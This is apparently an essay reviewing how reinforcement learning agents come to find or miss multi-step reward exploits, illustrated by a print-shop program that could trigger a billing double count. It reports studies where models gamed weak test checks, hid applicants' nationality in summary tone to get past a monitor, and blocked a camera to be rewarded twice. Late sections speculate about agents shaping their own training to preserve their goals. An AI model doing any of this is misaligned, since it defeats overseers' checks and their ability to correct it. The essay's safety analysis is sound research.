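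Osband and colleagues' Behaviour Suite includes two tests of delay and distraction. Both use an "umbrella problem", in which only the agent's first decision matters and a chain of irrelevant events follows. One test varies the length of the chain from 1 to 100, and the other varies the number of irrelevant features the agent observes, also from 1 to 100. Each allows 1,000 attempts. DQN did quite well on the suite's credit-assignment tests as a group, and on simple tasks with added reward noise of up to σ = 10. An actor-critic with a recurrent network usually did worse, except on memory tests.

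The version with a growing chain tests only credit assignment by Ni and colleagues' measures, because the agent's current observation is enough to predict what comes next. The print-shop program's current observation is not enough, because nothing on its screen shows that a double count is coming.

The noise formula suggests why an agent can still learn in a problem like this despite delay and distraction. Suppose each of 99 irrelevant steps adds or subtracts one unit of reward at random, and the right first decision is worth two units more than the wrong one. If the agent makes each choice half the time, p(1 − p) replaces p in the formula, and reaching z = 2 takes about 400 attempts. If it makes the right choice only once in a thousand attempts, it needs about 100,000. The delay and the noise are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the agent tries the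 better action.

### When only the exploit earns anything

Now suppose ordinary jobs earn nothing, so the double count is the only source of reward. The first attempt that uses the exploit then stands out immediately. When p = 0.01, it comes after 100 attempts on average.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, prove a limit on learning when only a rare event earns reward. They define the signal-to-noise ratio of one attempt's update, in any given direction, as the update's average divided by its root mean square. The average is proportional to the event's probability, p, but the root mean square is proportional to √p, so the ratio is at most √p. Reliably estimating the direction in which to change the policy therefore takes on the order of 1/p attempts, however large the reward is.

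The proof assumes that all attempts come from the starting policy, so it describes the beginning of training, before successes have raised p. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a related upper limit on the size of the update, proportional to √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.01, this limit is a fifth of its value at p = 0.5.

The noise formula and Song and colleagues' bound fit together. In the two-action model with an accurate baseline, the signal-to-noise ratio of one attempt is about

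√p · Δ/√(Δ² + σ²)

With no other variation in reward, this equals √p, the highest value the bound allows. With Δ = 1 and σ = 10, it is about a tenth of that, so learning takes about a hundred times as many attempts.

An exploit is therefore easiest to credit when ordinary work earns no reward. If the print-shop program cannot complete a batch of orders, every honest attempt scores zero, and even a small double count stands out. On a normal day, the same double count could go unnoticed for tens of thousands of attempts. Tasks that a program always fails are worth checking separately, because the noise there may be close to zero and an estimate of σ from typical performance may be too high.

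### Credit for irrelevant actions

An agent can learn an exploit from whole-attempt credit even though this also strengthens several hundred irrelevant actions. The credit condition therefore doesn't require the reward to reinforce only the right actions.

The difference appears only over many attempts. Suppose the program starts each day with either a poster or a leaflet, chosen at random. Of 400 exploit attempts, about 200 will start with a poster and 200 with a leaflet, so Δ strengthens each choice about equally often and the effects roughly cancel. The resubmissions occur in all 400, so their effects add up. In general, if an action has no influence on reward, its average REINFORCE update is zero, so crediting it adds noise to training but no bias.

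This works without a model of the billing system because the agent samples its actions at random, given what it observes. Training is in effect a randomised experiment, so hidden events cannot systematically coincide with one action more than another.

Judging credit from a written record is less reliable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language-model training, gives an example in which a hidden coin flip determines the action and the reward is always 1. The record is the same whether the action helped or did harm, so no method that uses only the record can distinguish these cases. This limitation matters for newer methods that ask a language model to decide which steps deserve credit.

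*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the signal-to-noise ratio depends on the way credit is assigned. It considers a task with n subproblems, each of which the model solves with the same probability once it has solved the ones before it. If the reward comes only when all n are solved, the ratio falls exponentially with n. If every action in the attempt receives credit for the fraction solved, the ratio falls only as 1/√n. For 100 subproblems with a 90 per cent chance each, the first method needs about 38,000 attempts and the second about 100, ignoring constant factors. Rewarding each turn for its own progress gives a higher ratio, which in the best case rises with n. Most of the gain comes from rewarding partial success, even when irrelevant actions also receive credit.

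Whole-attempt credit also works in practice, as Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Plain GRPO reached success rates of 77.6 per cent on ALFWorld and 66.1 per cent on WebShop.

Their own method, HCAPO, raised these to 91.4 and 73.8 per cent. After a successful attempt, it shows the model the outcome and recalculates how likely the model would be to take each action. Actions whose recalculated likelihood is above the attempt's average get extra credit. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9 per cent.

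Finer credit would probably help less with an outside exploit, because assigning it requires some knowledge of which steps matter. If a model has no information about the billing system, being told that the day went well gives it no reason to assign resubmissions a higher probability. HCAPO would therefore probably give resubmissions little extra credit. They would still keep their ordinary GRPO credit, because HCAPO ignores negative hindsight judgements in successful attempts. Fu and colleagues' method takes its intermediate goals from a reference solution, which would not normally include an outside exploit.

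Zhang also describes CARL, which matched its baseline with 72 per cent fewer gradient updates by training only on decisions where the policy is uncertain. A policy that almost never resubmits is not uncertain about whether to resubmit, so such a method might leave out the steps that make up the exploit.

Accidental credit can do harm when training averages over too few attempts. Zhang cites work on an "echo trap", in which agents trained with whole-attempt credit fell into repetitive behaviour, such as repeatedly making the same tool call. One explanation is that the updates were too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones. In the print shop, an agent with a habit of repeating its last action would be much more likely to happen on a run of resubmissions.

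### Long delays and narrow targets

With whole-attempt credit and no discount, delay slows learning far less than the need for a precise sequence of actions does. Vastola and Rajan (2026) separate the two effects in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. In their mathematical model, an agent chooses a velocity for each of M time steps and earns most of its reward for finishing close to a target. They call a reward spatially sparse when few actions earn it, and temporally sparse when it comes only after a sequence of actions.

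With REINFORCE, learning time grew exponentially with both the number of dimensions in which the agent had to hit the target and its starting distance from the target. The number of time steps did not affect how long the agent took to learn to reach the target. Late rewards only added a further phase in which the agent learned to take a straighter path. Adjusting the amount of random exploration to the remaining distance reduced the growth in learning time with starting distance from exponential to cubic.

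Delay may hinder learning more in practice than it does in this model, which makes three simplifications. Vastola and Rajan average over many attempts, which removes the noise from their updates and with it the σ²/Δ² term. The policy has separate parameters for each time step, and the agent cannot react to anything that happens during the attempt. The agent can also offset a small error at one step with its action at another, whereas exploiting a billing fault may require every action to be exactly right.

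Still, the print-shop formulas give a similar result. At q = 0.1, doubling the length of the exploit from four steps to eight makes the wait for the first hit 10,000 times as long. If noise builds up steadily, doubling the delay only doubles the number of attempts needed to credit the exploit. So unless the learner discounts heavily or relies on one-step updates, a slow payoff is a much weaker reason to consider an exploit safe than the number of precise steps it takes.

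Researchers have not yet tested this on language-model agents over long delays. According to Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, they had evaluated current credit-assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, where each turn is one response from the model. Software-engineering agents routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more. Attempts in one such set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so the delay between the first action and a final reward was more than twice as many turns as in the longest of those evaluations.

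## Effects that fall outside the credited period

Now suppose the billing system posts its double counts overnight, and training treats each working day as one attempt. The extra reward Δ then arrives in the next day's total, so training credits it to that day's actions rather than to the resubmissions that produced it.

In the two-action model, a program that used the exploit yesterday earns Δ more today whatever it does today. The delayed Δ therefore cancels out of the average update, just as the ordinary reward r does. If using the exploit also lowers that day's reward by c because of lost work, the average update is −p(1 − p)c, and training makes the exploit rarer.

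Extra attempts can overcome noise and delay within an attempt, but they don't help a program learn an exploit whose benefit falls outside the credited period, unless something else carries credit across the boundary. A program that hits the exploit every tenth day gets no more credit for it than one that hits it once in a million days, and it incurs the exploit's drawbacks far more often.

### Where the credited period ends

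Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural unit such as a game or a working day, from the incentivized episode, the period over which training pushes a model to improve its results. The two can differ. For example, even if the prediction of one token is called an episode, a language model can have a reason to prepare for later tokens, because standard training also rewards computation at one token that helps to predict later ones.

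Reinforcement learning has similar pitfalls. PPO often splits a long run into segments and adds the estimated value of each segment's final state to that segment's return. If that estimate is higher when a double count is pending, actions in the segment get credit for the double count even though it happens in a later segment.

Carlsmith was unsure whether plain policy-gradient methods might also reinforce behavior for its effects outside the credited period. An agent that starts a day in a good position earns more than expected, so training might strengthen whatever policy put it there. The two-action model rules this out for REINFORCE. A surprisingly good day strengthens whichever action the program happens to take that day, and over many days the effects on the two actions cancel.

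### Present, revealed and pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested which learning algorithms pursue only effects that fall within the credited period. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives later. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable.

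They use three terms for an incentive:

- It is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually carries out the behaviour.

Triggering the overnight double count raises the shop's total reward, so the incentive is present, but it is hidden from a program that gets credit one day at a time. Switching to week-long attempts would reveal the incentive, but the program might still not pursue it because the sequence is too long to find by chance. So a learner's failure to use an exploit doesn't by itself show that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

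### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent is its own previous action. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. With a discount factor of γ, the net gain from cooperating is −1/2 + γ, which is positive only if γ is above 1/2. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent is trained to maximize only the current round's reward. The agent does not observe its previous action, and its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting.

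In a second test, a supervised learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variation at the next step. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error at that step but reduces the error at the next.

Plain training almost never revealed the incentive in either test. REINFORCE learned to defect, and the supervised learner made the honest prediction.

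### Selection over a longer period

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT), which runs many learners side by side. Every T steps, PBT ranks the learners by their latest reward, overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Between selections, each learner still trained with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0. Agents in large populations with short intervals between selections often learned to cooperate.

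The reward table explains why. A policy that cooperates with a fixed probability x earns an average reward of (x − 1)/2, which rises with x. Comparing learners therefore favours those that cooperate more, even though each REINFORCE update favours defection. PBT copies the network's parameters as well as its settings, so a successful learner's policy spreads directly.

To test whether the longer time scale alone was enough, the researchers replaced PBT with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only when T was greater than 1. PBT had produced cooperation even at T = 1, so it must also have had another way to carry credit across rounds.

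*Scheming AIs* gives a larger example of selection, in which developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the agent that does best in the last game. This favours an agent that sacrifices earlier games to win the last one, even if the training within each game gives no credit for that. Researchers who try many algorithms and keep those that work best apply a similar pressure. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases.

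Suppose the print shop's owners run several versions of the program for 30 days each and keep the one with the highest total. With Δ = 1 and daily variation of σ = 10, a version that uses the exploit on 1 per cent of days gains 0.3 on average, while chance moves its total by about 55. Even a version that uses it on half of all days gains 15. One round of selection would barely favour the exploit, although the effect could add up over repeated rounds, and comparing all the versions on the same orders would reduce the noise.

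### Correlation with past behaviour

Credit can also leak because an agent's current policy is evidence of what it did earlier. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high reward. PBT at T = 1 responds to this correlation. In an example by Krueger and colleagues, five learners are cooperating when one of them switches to defecting. It scores 1/2 while the others score 0, and PBT copies it. One round later, the original defector has the lowest score of the five, −1/2. Its copy falls to −1/2 in the following round, while the remaining cooperators still score 0.

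To isolate this route, the researchers used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no selection between learners. The agent took its preferred action 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent of the time, and its value estimate for each action was the average of all the rewards that action had ever earned. While its preference stays fixed, the average rewards are:

| Preferred action | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
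|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting earns half a point more in both rows. But the agent's estimates mix the two rows, because its preference changes during training. Most of its cooperation comes from periods in the top row, and much of its defection comes from periods in the bottom row. If it prefers cooperating about 94 per cent of the time, both estimates are about −0.05, so the agent has no reason to favour either action.

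The tie also tends to restore itself. If defecting starts to look better, the agent switches to it, gains half a point once, and then mostly loses half a point per round until the estimate for defecting falls again. This calculation predicts about 89 per cent cooperation, although it ignores the rounds just after each switch. In the experiment, the agents that kept cooperating did so 80 to 90 per cent of the time, with both estimates near −0.07.

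Q-learning kept cooperating in three of the five runs in the paper's main text and in 10 of 30 runs overall. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. To get this result, however, they gave each agent an artificial memory of defecting and losing half a point, and started the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this set-up, Q-learning always learned to defect.

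A theoretical result limits this kind of leakage. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises work by Bell and colleagues on environments whose rewards or transitions depend on the agent's policy. In these environments, value-based learners can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that looks at least as good as every alternative while the agent is following it. Constant cooperation is not ratifiable here, because an agent that always cooperates would find that defecting earns more. This fits the experiment, in which the agents hovered around a tie and never settled on full cooperation.

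The leak depends on the agent not seeing the state its previous action produced. If it could see that action, it would keep separate estimates for the two rows of the reward table, and defecting would earn more in both.

It also depends on mixing data from different versions of the policy. REINFORCE avoids it by updating only on actions from the current policy. Value learners that store and reuse old experience are more exposed, at least in principle.

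For the print shop, correlation matters only if the program goes through periods of frequent resubmission. If it resubmits in the right order one day in a thousand, the day after an exploit is almost always ordinary, so nearly all the late reward goes to ordinary work. Leakage through selection also favours habits already common in at least one learner, so neither route makes a rare exploit easier to discover.

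### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to block both routes. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy as often as every step. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. A learner that cooperates therefore gives up reward, and the learner that follows it into that copy gets the benefit. Under PBT, cooperating then makes a learner less likely to survive, because it raises a rival's score. Swapping also breaks the correlation, since each learner inherits a state determined by another learner's action.

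With swapping, no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time, and the unwanted behaviour in both simple tests fell to nearly the level of plain training. The main exception was PBT with ten learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. This is probably because constant copying makes a small population nearly identical, so each learner inherits a state from a learner much like itself.

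Swapping failed in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how well the top article suited them. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The simulated users changed even under plain training, because the researchers built these effects into the simulation.

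Adding PBT with 20 learners improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further and sped up changes in who used the service. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. PBT caused more change than plain training only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60 per cent. Below that level, it caused less.

Context swapping had no clear effect on how much the users changed under PBT, and it made learning harder without PBT. The researchers attribute this to the 20 copies drifting apart after starting with the same users, so that the best recommendations in one copy were no longer the best in another.

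The print shop's owners could use the same method by moving each program to a different branch every night. This would work best if the branches had similar customers. It would also require each double count to be credited only to the branch where it happened. If head office pooled the extra income and shared it among all the programs, a program would receive part of the reward for its own resubmissions wherever it went.

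### Cutting credit short on purpose

Developers can also choose a short credited period to keep a model from learning exploits that take several steps. The difficulty is that useful work often takes several steps too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of the useful foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

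immediate reward + expected later rewards

while MONA maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer gives it without seeing what the action leads to. In practice, the researchers split each attempt into one-step attempts, add the approval to each step's reward, and use ordinary policy-gradient updates.

MONA provably removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. In the proof, an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of cause and effect runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective. Under MONA, no chain through later states reaches such a reward. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

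The researchers tested MONA on exploits that require at least two steps. Two of the three tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The scoring checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often repeated one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models tried multi-step exploits during training, so the difference came from how training assigned credit, not from what the models sampled.

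In the second test, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The correct answer matched nationality in every case but cash flow in only 70 per cent. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model using cash flow alone can score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The ordinarily trained model exceeded this by encoding nationality in the tone of its summary, which was more doubtful about English applicants than Welsh ones. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without that change.

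The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in the tone. They think the starting model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so during training it came upon the hidden method first.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The attempt ends when a camera detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect the reward twice. In the final results with PPO, agents given ordinary training used this exploit 91.5 per cent of the time, and agents trained with MONA used it 0 per cent of the time. The researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.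 Failure to find the exploit cannot explain this result, because the starting policy already used it.

### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA misses out on good strategies as well as bad ones if the overseer cannot see their point. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and preferred closer monitoring.

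How much performance MONA loses depends on the approval. If approval equals the expected later reward under an expert's policy, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. In Camera Dropbox, agents without any approval could solve the task only with a longer credited period. Lengthening the period generally improved performance but made the camera exploit more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the exploit appeared only at longer periods. The print shop's owners could not use this result to choose a safe period, because they do not know how many steps it takes to exploit the billing fault.

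### How exploits can return

Approval can carry credit back across the boundary if it depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decision a separate, frozen model made after reading the summary. The trained model soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the summary's tone. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score.

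In the print shop, the overseer should therefore judge a resubmission before looking at the books. An overseer who doesn't know about the fault has no reason to approve of resubmitting a finished job. If the overseer checks the next day's income first, their approval will reward the double count.

MONA doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid multi-step exploits. A first step might earn immediate reward for some other reason and set up the exploit by accident. For instance, splitting a large order might speed up today's work and also cause a double count overnight. Training would reinforce the splitting even though it gave no credit for the double count. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming test, the model could still have written the expected test outputs directly into its code.

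A fourth experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether the credit cut-off prevents an exploit. Two agents competed in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, which briefly raised their rewards, but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the complicated training set-up. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present but the agents did not pursue it, even without a cut-off.

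The same uncertainty affects a later test, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). Heath confirmed the gap between 91.5 and 0 per cent from the original study's released data, without repeating its full PPO training, and then replaced the ideal approval with approval from small trained classifiers. The best run never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval. These runs used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to use the exploit.

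## What planning with a model adds

The learners discussed so far have to carry out an exploit before its payoff can affect them. A planner can skip this step if its model predicts the payoff.

Suppose the print-shop program has an accurate model of the billing system, including the fault, and loses 0.1 units of reward each time it resubmits a job. The exploit takes four resubmissions and adds Δ = 1, so the planner calculates a net gain of 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 and can use the exploit on its first day. To find it, the planner simulates all 3⁴ = 81 sequences of four actions. An eight-step exploit requires 6,561 simulations, which take about seven seconds at a thousand per second. A program that chose actions at random and had one chance a day would take 18 years on average to find it. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with k, but the planner needs computation rather than experience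 to search them.

Delay and noise also matter less. If the model predicts that the double count will arrive 500 steps later, the planner adds it to the sequence's score without averaging over thousands of attempts. The planner's objective still has to include the payoff. A planner that maximises only today's reward may correctly predict an overnight double count, but causing it would not raise the sequence's score.

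Without the billing system in the model, the same sequence scores −0.4, however much the planner searches. This planner will probably resubmit less often than a program that explores at random, because it has calculated that resubmitting is a waste.

A planner that only suspects a fault may still test for it. Suppose it gives the fault a 1 per cent chance of being real, and one test would settle the question. The planner loses 0.4 in reward by testing if there is no fault, and gains 0.6 a day from then on if there is one. Testing is worthwhile if more than 66 days remain, so a planner that counts a whole year's reward would test even though it thinks the fault is 99 per cent likely not to exist.

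### An exponential gap

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that a model can exponentially reduce the experience a learner needs. In the task they constructed, the agent makes k choices, each between two actions, and only one sequence earns a reward. The state includes a list of k entries that records the choices. At the end, every entry with a wrong choice changes to a 2. The reward is 1 if the list contains no 2s, and 0 otherwise.

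In the print shop, this would be like getting a receipt at closing time with a cross beside each wrong step. The double count would still require every step to be right. A learner that understands the receipt needs only one failed attempt, after which it reverses the choices marked as wrong and succeeds. A learner that tries one sequence after another needs about half a million attempts on average for k = 20.

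The model is easy to learn because each entry depends only on its previous value, the current step and the action. Tasks like this, in which each part of the state depends on only a few other parts, are called factored. For k = 20, about 14,000 numbers can describe how the row changes. If each entry could depend on all the others, the description would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ numbers.

The theorem defines a model-free learner as one that uses only the numbers that a given collection of value functions or policies assigns to the state, never the state itself. In the proof, this collection contains the best value function and the best policy for each of the 2ᵏ possible winning sequences. All these value functions assign the final state a 1 if it has no 2s and a 0 otherwise, so the learner gets the same zeros whether it made one mistake or 20. The values at earlier steps depend only on the actions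 taken so far, which the learner already knows.

To complete the proof, Sun and colleagues compare this task with another in which a single mistake turns the whole row into 2s. In that second task, no algorithm can do much better than trying the sequences one by one. Since a model-free learner receives the same numbers in both tasks, it needs on the order of 2ᵏ attempts in both.

REINFORCE and GRPO would need about that many anyway, because they get no useful signal before the first success. The theorem also shows that even clever exploration cannot help a learner restricted to these values.

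Sun and colleagues also give a general model-based algorithm. It starts with a set of candidate models, picks the one that predicts the highest achievable reward, and follows the best policy under that model. If the reward falls short of the prediction, the algorithm collects more data, discards the candidates that fit the data badly, and tries again. In the print shop, a candidate with an exploitable billing fault would predict more reward than an otherwise identical one without it, so the algorithm would tend to test for the fault early.

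### What the theorem leaves open

The algorithm's guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates. If none of them includes a billing system, the algorithm has no reason to test for a billing fault.

An agent may still need many attempts even when the true model is among its candidates. Sun and colleagues construct a second family of tasks in which every sequence of actions yields a reward half the time, except one that yields it slightly more often. The agent sees nothing else that would help it find that sequence. Any learner, with or without a model, then needs on the order of Aᵏ/g² attempts, where A is the number of actions and g is the advantage of the best sequence.

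The original print shop is closer to this second family, because its program gets no receipt. If the program must learn from reward alone which sequence triggers the fault, it still faces an exponential search even if it builds a model. A model helps when knowledge of the fault comes from somewhere else, or when failed attempts leave visible clues.

The exponential gap also depends on which value functions the model-free learner has. Sun and colleagues show that adding value functions for some simple extra rewards, such as a reward for the third entry not being a 2, lets the learner reconstruct the whole row and then solve the task in a constant number of attempts. A large neural network that reads the state directly may have the same information, but REINFORCE would still not use it to work out which choices were wrong.

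If a table can list every situation, the definition of model-free does not exclude any learner. Sun and colleagues cite work suggesting that learners with and without a model then need almost the same amount of experience. This fits the success of directed exploration without a model in Deep Sea. For larger problems, Sun and colleagues measure difficulty by the "witness rank", roughly the number of different kinds of experience needed to rule out every wrong model. Steier includes it among the measures that can replace the number of situations in learning guarantees.

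Planning with a model reduces the experience an agent needs, but the computation may still be impractical. Sun and colleagues know of no efficient way to run their general algorithm, and planning in factored tasks is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Their guarantee for factored tasks is also loose: ignoring constants and logarithms, it promises fewer than 2ᵏ attempts only when k is above about 75, even for a rough solution. The receipt task is much easier than this guarantee implies, because one failure reveals the answer.

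### Model-free training can produce a learner or a planner

The theorem restricts the information available to a learning algorithm, but a policy trained by a model-free algorithm may itself learn or plan. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made this objection to Turner's claim that a trained agent does not optimise reward.

In Gwern's example, an agent chooses between a left and a right lever, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns through REINFORCE to choose left. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly shifts its choice to the right.

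A network with memory can be trained in the same way, except that it sees its past rewards and the levers are swapped from time to time. After a swap, it chooses the wrong lever a few times and then abruptly switches to the other, even if its parameters are frozen. It has learned to infer from a run of failures that the reward has moved. If it could also see a sign showing which lever gives the reward, it could learn to switch without failing first.

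Gwern concludes that even if a training algorithm does not itself optimise reward, the systems it produces may. He compares this to evolution, which does not plan but produced humans, who do.

Fast switching alone is weak evidence of planning, however. Gwern points out that a one-line rule, such as changing levers when recent rewards are low, can also produce it. The models in the key-and-hammer game may have learned either to plan or to follow such a rule when they began to switch tools after two failures.

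Suppose a model-free algorithm trains the print shop program in hundreds of shops, each with a different billing fault, and shows it each day's income. The program might learn to try unusual sequences and repeat any that raise income. It could then find the fault in a new shop without further changes to its parameters. But it would need to see the income, or something that tracks it, and some of the training shops would need faults that it could find by chance. The sampling and credit conditions would still apply to learning the habit of testing, but not separately to each new fault.

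Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from explicit search for reward. Gwern thinks this describes AlphaZero, a program that learned Go through self-play and search, but Turner denies it. The disagreement matters little for exploits outside the game. AlphaZero plans with the rules of Go, so its search cannot reveal an exploit in the computer that runs the game.

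### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) present direct evidence of planning inside a model-free agent. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had trained for 250 million steps without an explicit model of the game. Its network has memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

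The researchers counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to choose actions.

To find the plans, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would next leave it and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

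The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans came mostly from individual examples. In some levels, the agent first planned an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box it planned to push to which target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans predicted its later actions better.

They then altered the network's activity in levels designed to have a short route and a long one, so that it represented the long route as the plan. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random changes of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes. The plans therefore influenced the agent's actions.

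The agent seems to search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. This can greatly shorten the search. With three actions and eight steps, a full forward search covers 6,561 sequences, while two four-step searches that meet in the middle cover about 162. A print-shop planner could also search from both ends, working backward from the double count, if it knew what triggers one.

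Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a similar agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban strongly rewards planning, and the main agent's grid-shaped memory suits the game's board.

### When the barrier weakens

A network that starts with random weights has no plans and no useful model, so early in training it can find an exploit only by chance. Later, it may learn to plan from ordinary rewards, because planning also helps with the intended task. In the Sokoban agent, internal plans and the ability to benefit from extra thinking time both appeared within the first 50 million steps.

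Once a planning policy represents the fault, qᵏ can badly underestimate the hit rate p. If the policy chooses to use the fault in one attempt in a thousand, the first use takes about a thousand attempts, rather than the trillion expected for four independent steps at q = 0.001. It is therefore not safe to assume that a value of p measured early in training holds for the whole run.

The Sokoban agent can probably solve a new level with a sequence of moves it has never made, because it has learned how boxes and walls behave. But its training gives it no way to predict an effect outside the board. So planning will first make it easier to find exploits that combine familiar effects in a new way. Exploits that depend on something the policy has neither observed nor learned about elsewhere will remain hard to find the longest.

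A policy may also predict an exploit's payoff without pursuing it. The Sokoban agent's plans end with boxes on targets. Similarly, a print-shop policy whose plans end with finished orders might correctly predict a double count but ignore it when choosing actions.

### Avoiding an exploit by foresight

A planner may even avoid an exploit because it foresees the effect on itself, as Byrnes argued in the comments on Turner's essay. He compared this to a person refusing to try cocaine because they foresee that taking it many times would lead to addiction. An agent that explored everything would have to try cocaine and drop an anvil on its own head. Byrnes expects designers to give agents enough foresight to avoid the anvil, and the same foresight would let them refuse the cocaine.

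Suppose the print-shop program has learned the goal of finishing orders, and it predicts that a double count would earn reward and lead training to strengthen resubmission. It might then avoid the exploit to keep its current goal. Only a fairly sophisticated planner could do this, because it would have to model both the billing fault and its own training.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent might do the opposite and protect its values by taking a reward it does not otherwise care about. Which strategy makes more sense depends on how training works. If training keeps whole policies according to their total reward, a policy can preserve itself by scoring well in any way it can. If training strengthens the particular desires that led to a reward, the agent protects its aims by not earning reward for other things.

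An agent also can't reliably avoid an exploit if exploration overrides its choices. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.3, the program would split a large order in at least one in ten opportunities, regardless of what its model predicted. A softmax policy could avoid the exploit almost completely.

Byrnes did not offer this as a safety proposal. He was unhappy that agents might lock in their values before those values were exactly what the programmers wanted.

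### Exploits that exist only in the model

Besides missing the billing fault, the planner's model can predict a payoff that doesn't exist. If it wrongly predicts a double count whenever the program holds three jobs in a row, the planner will hold jobs and lose reward.

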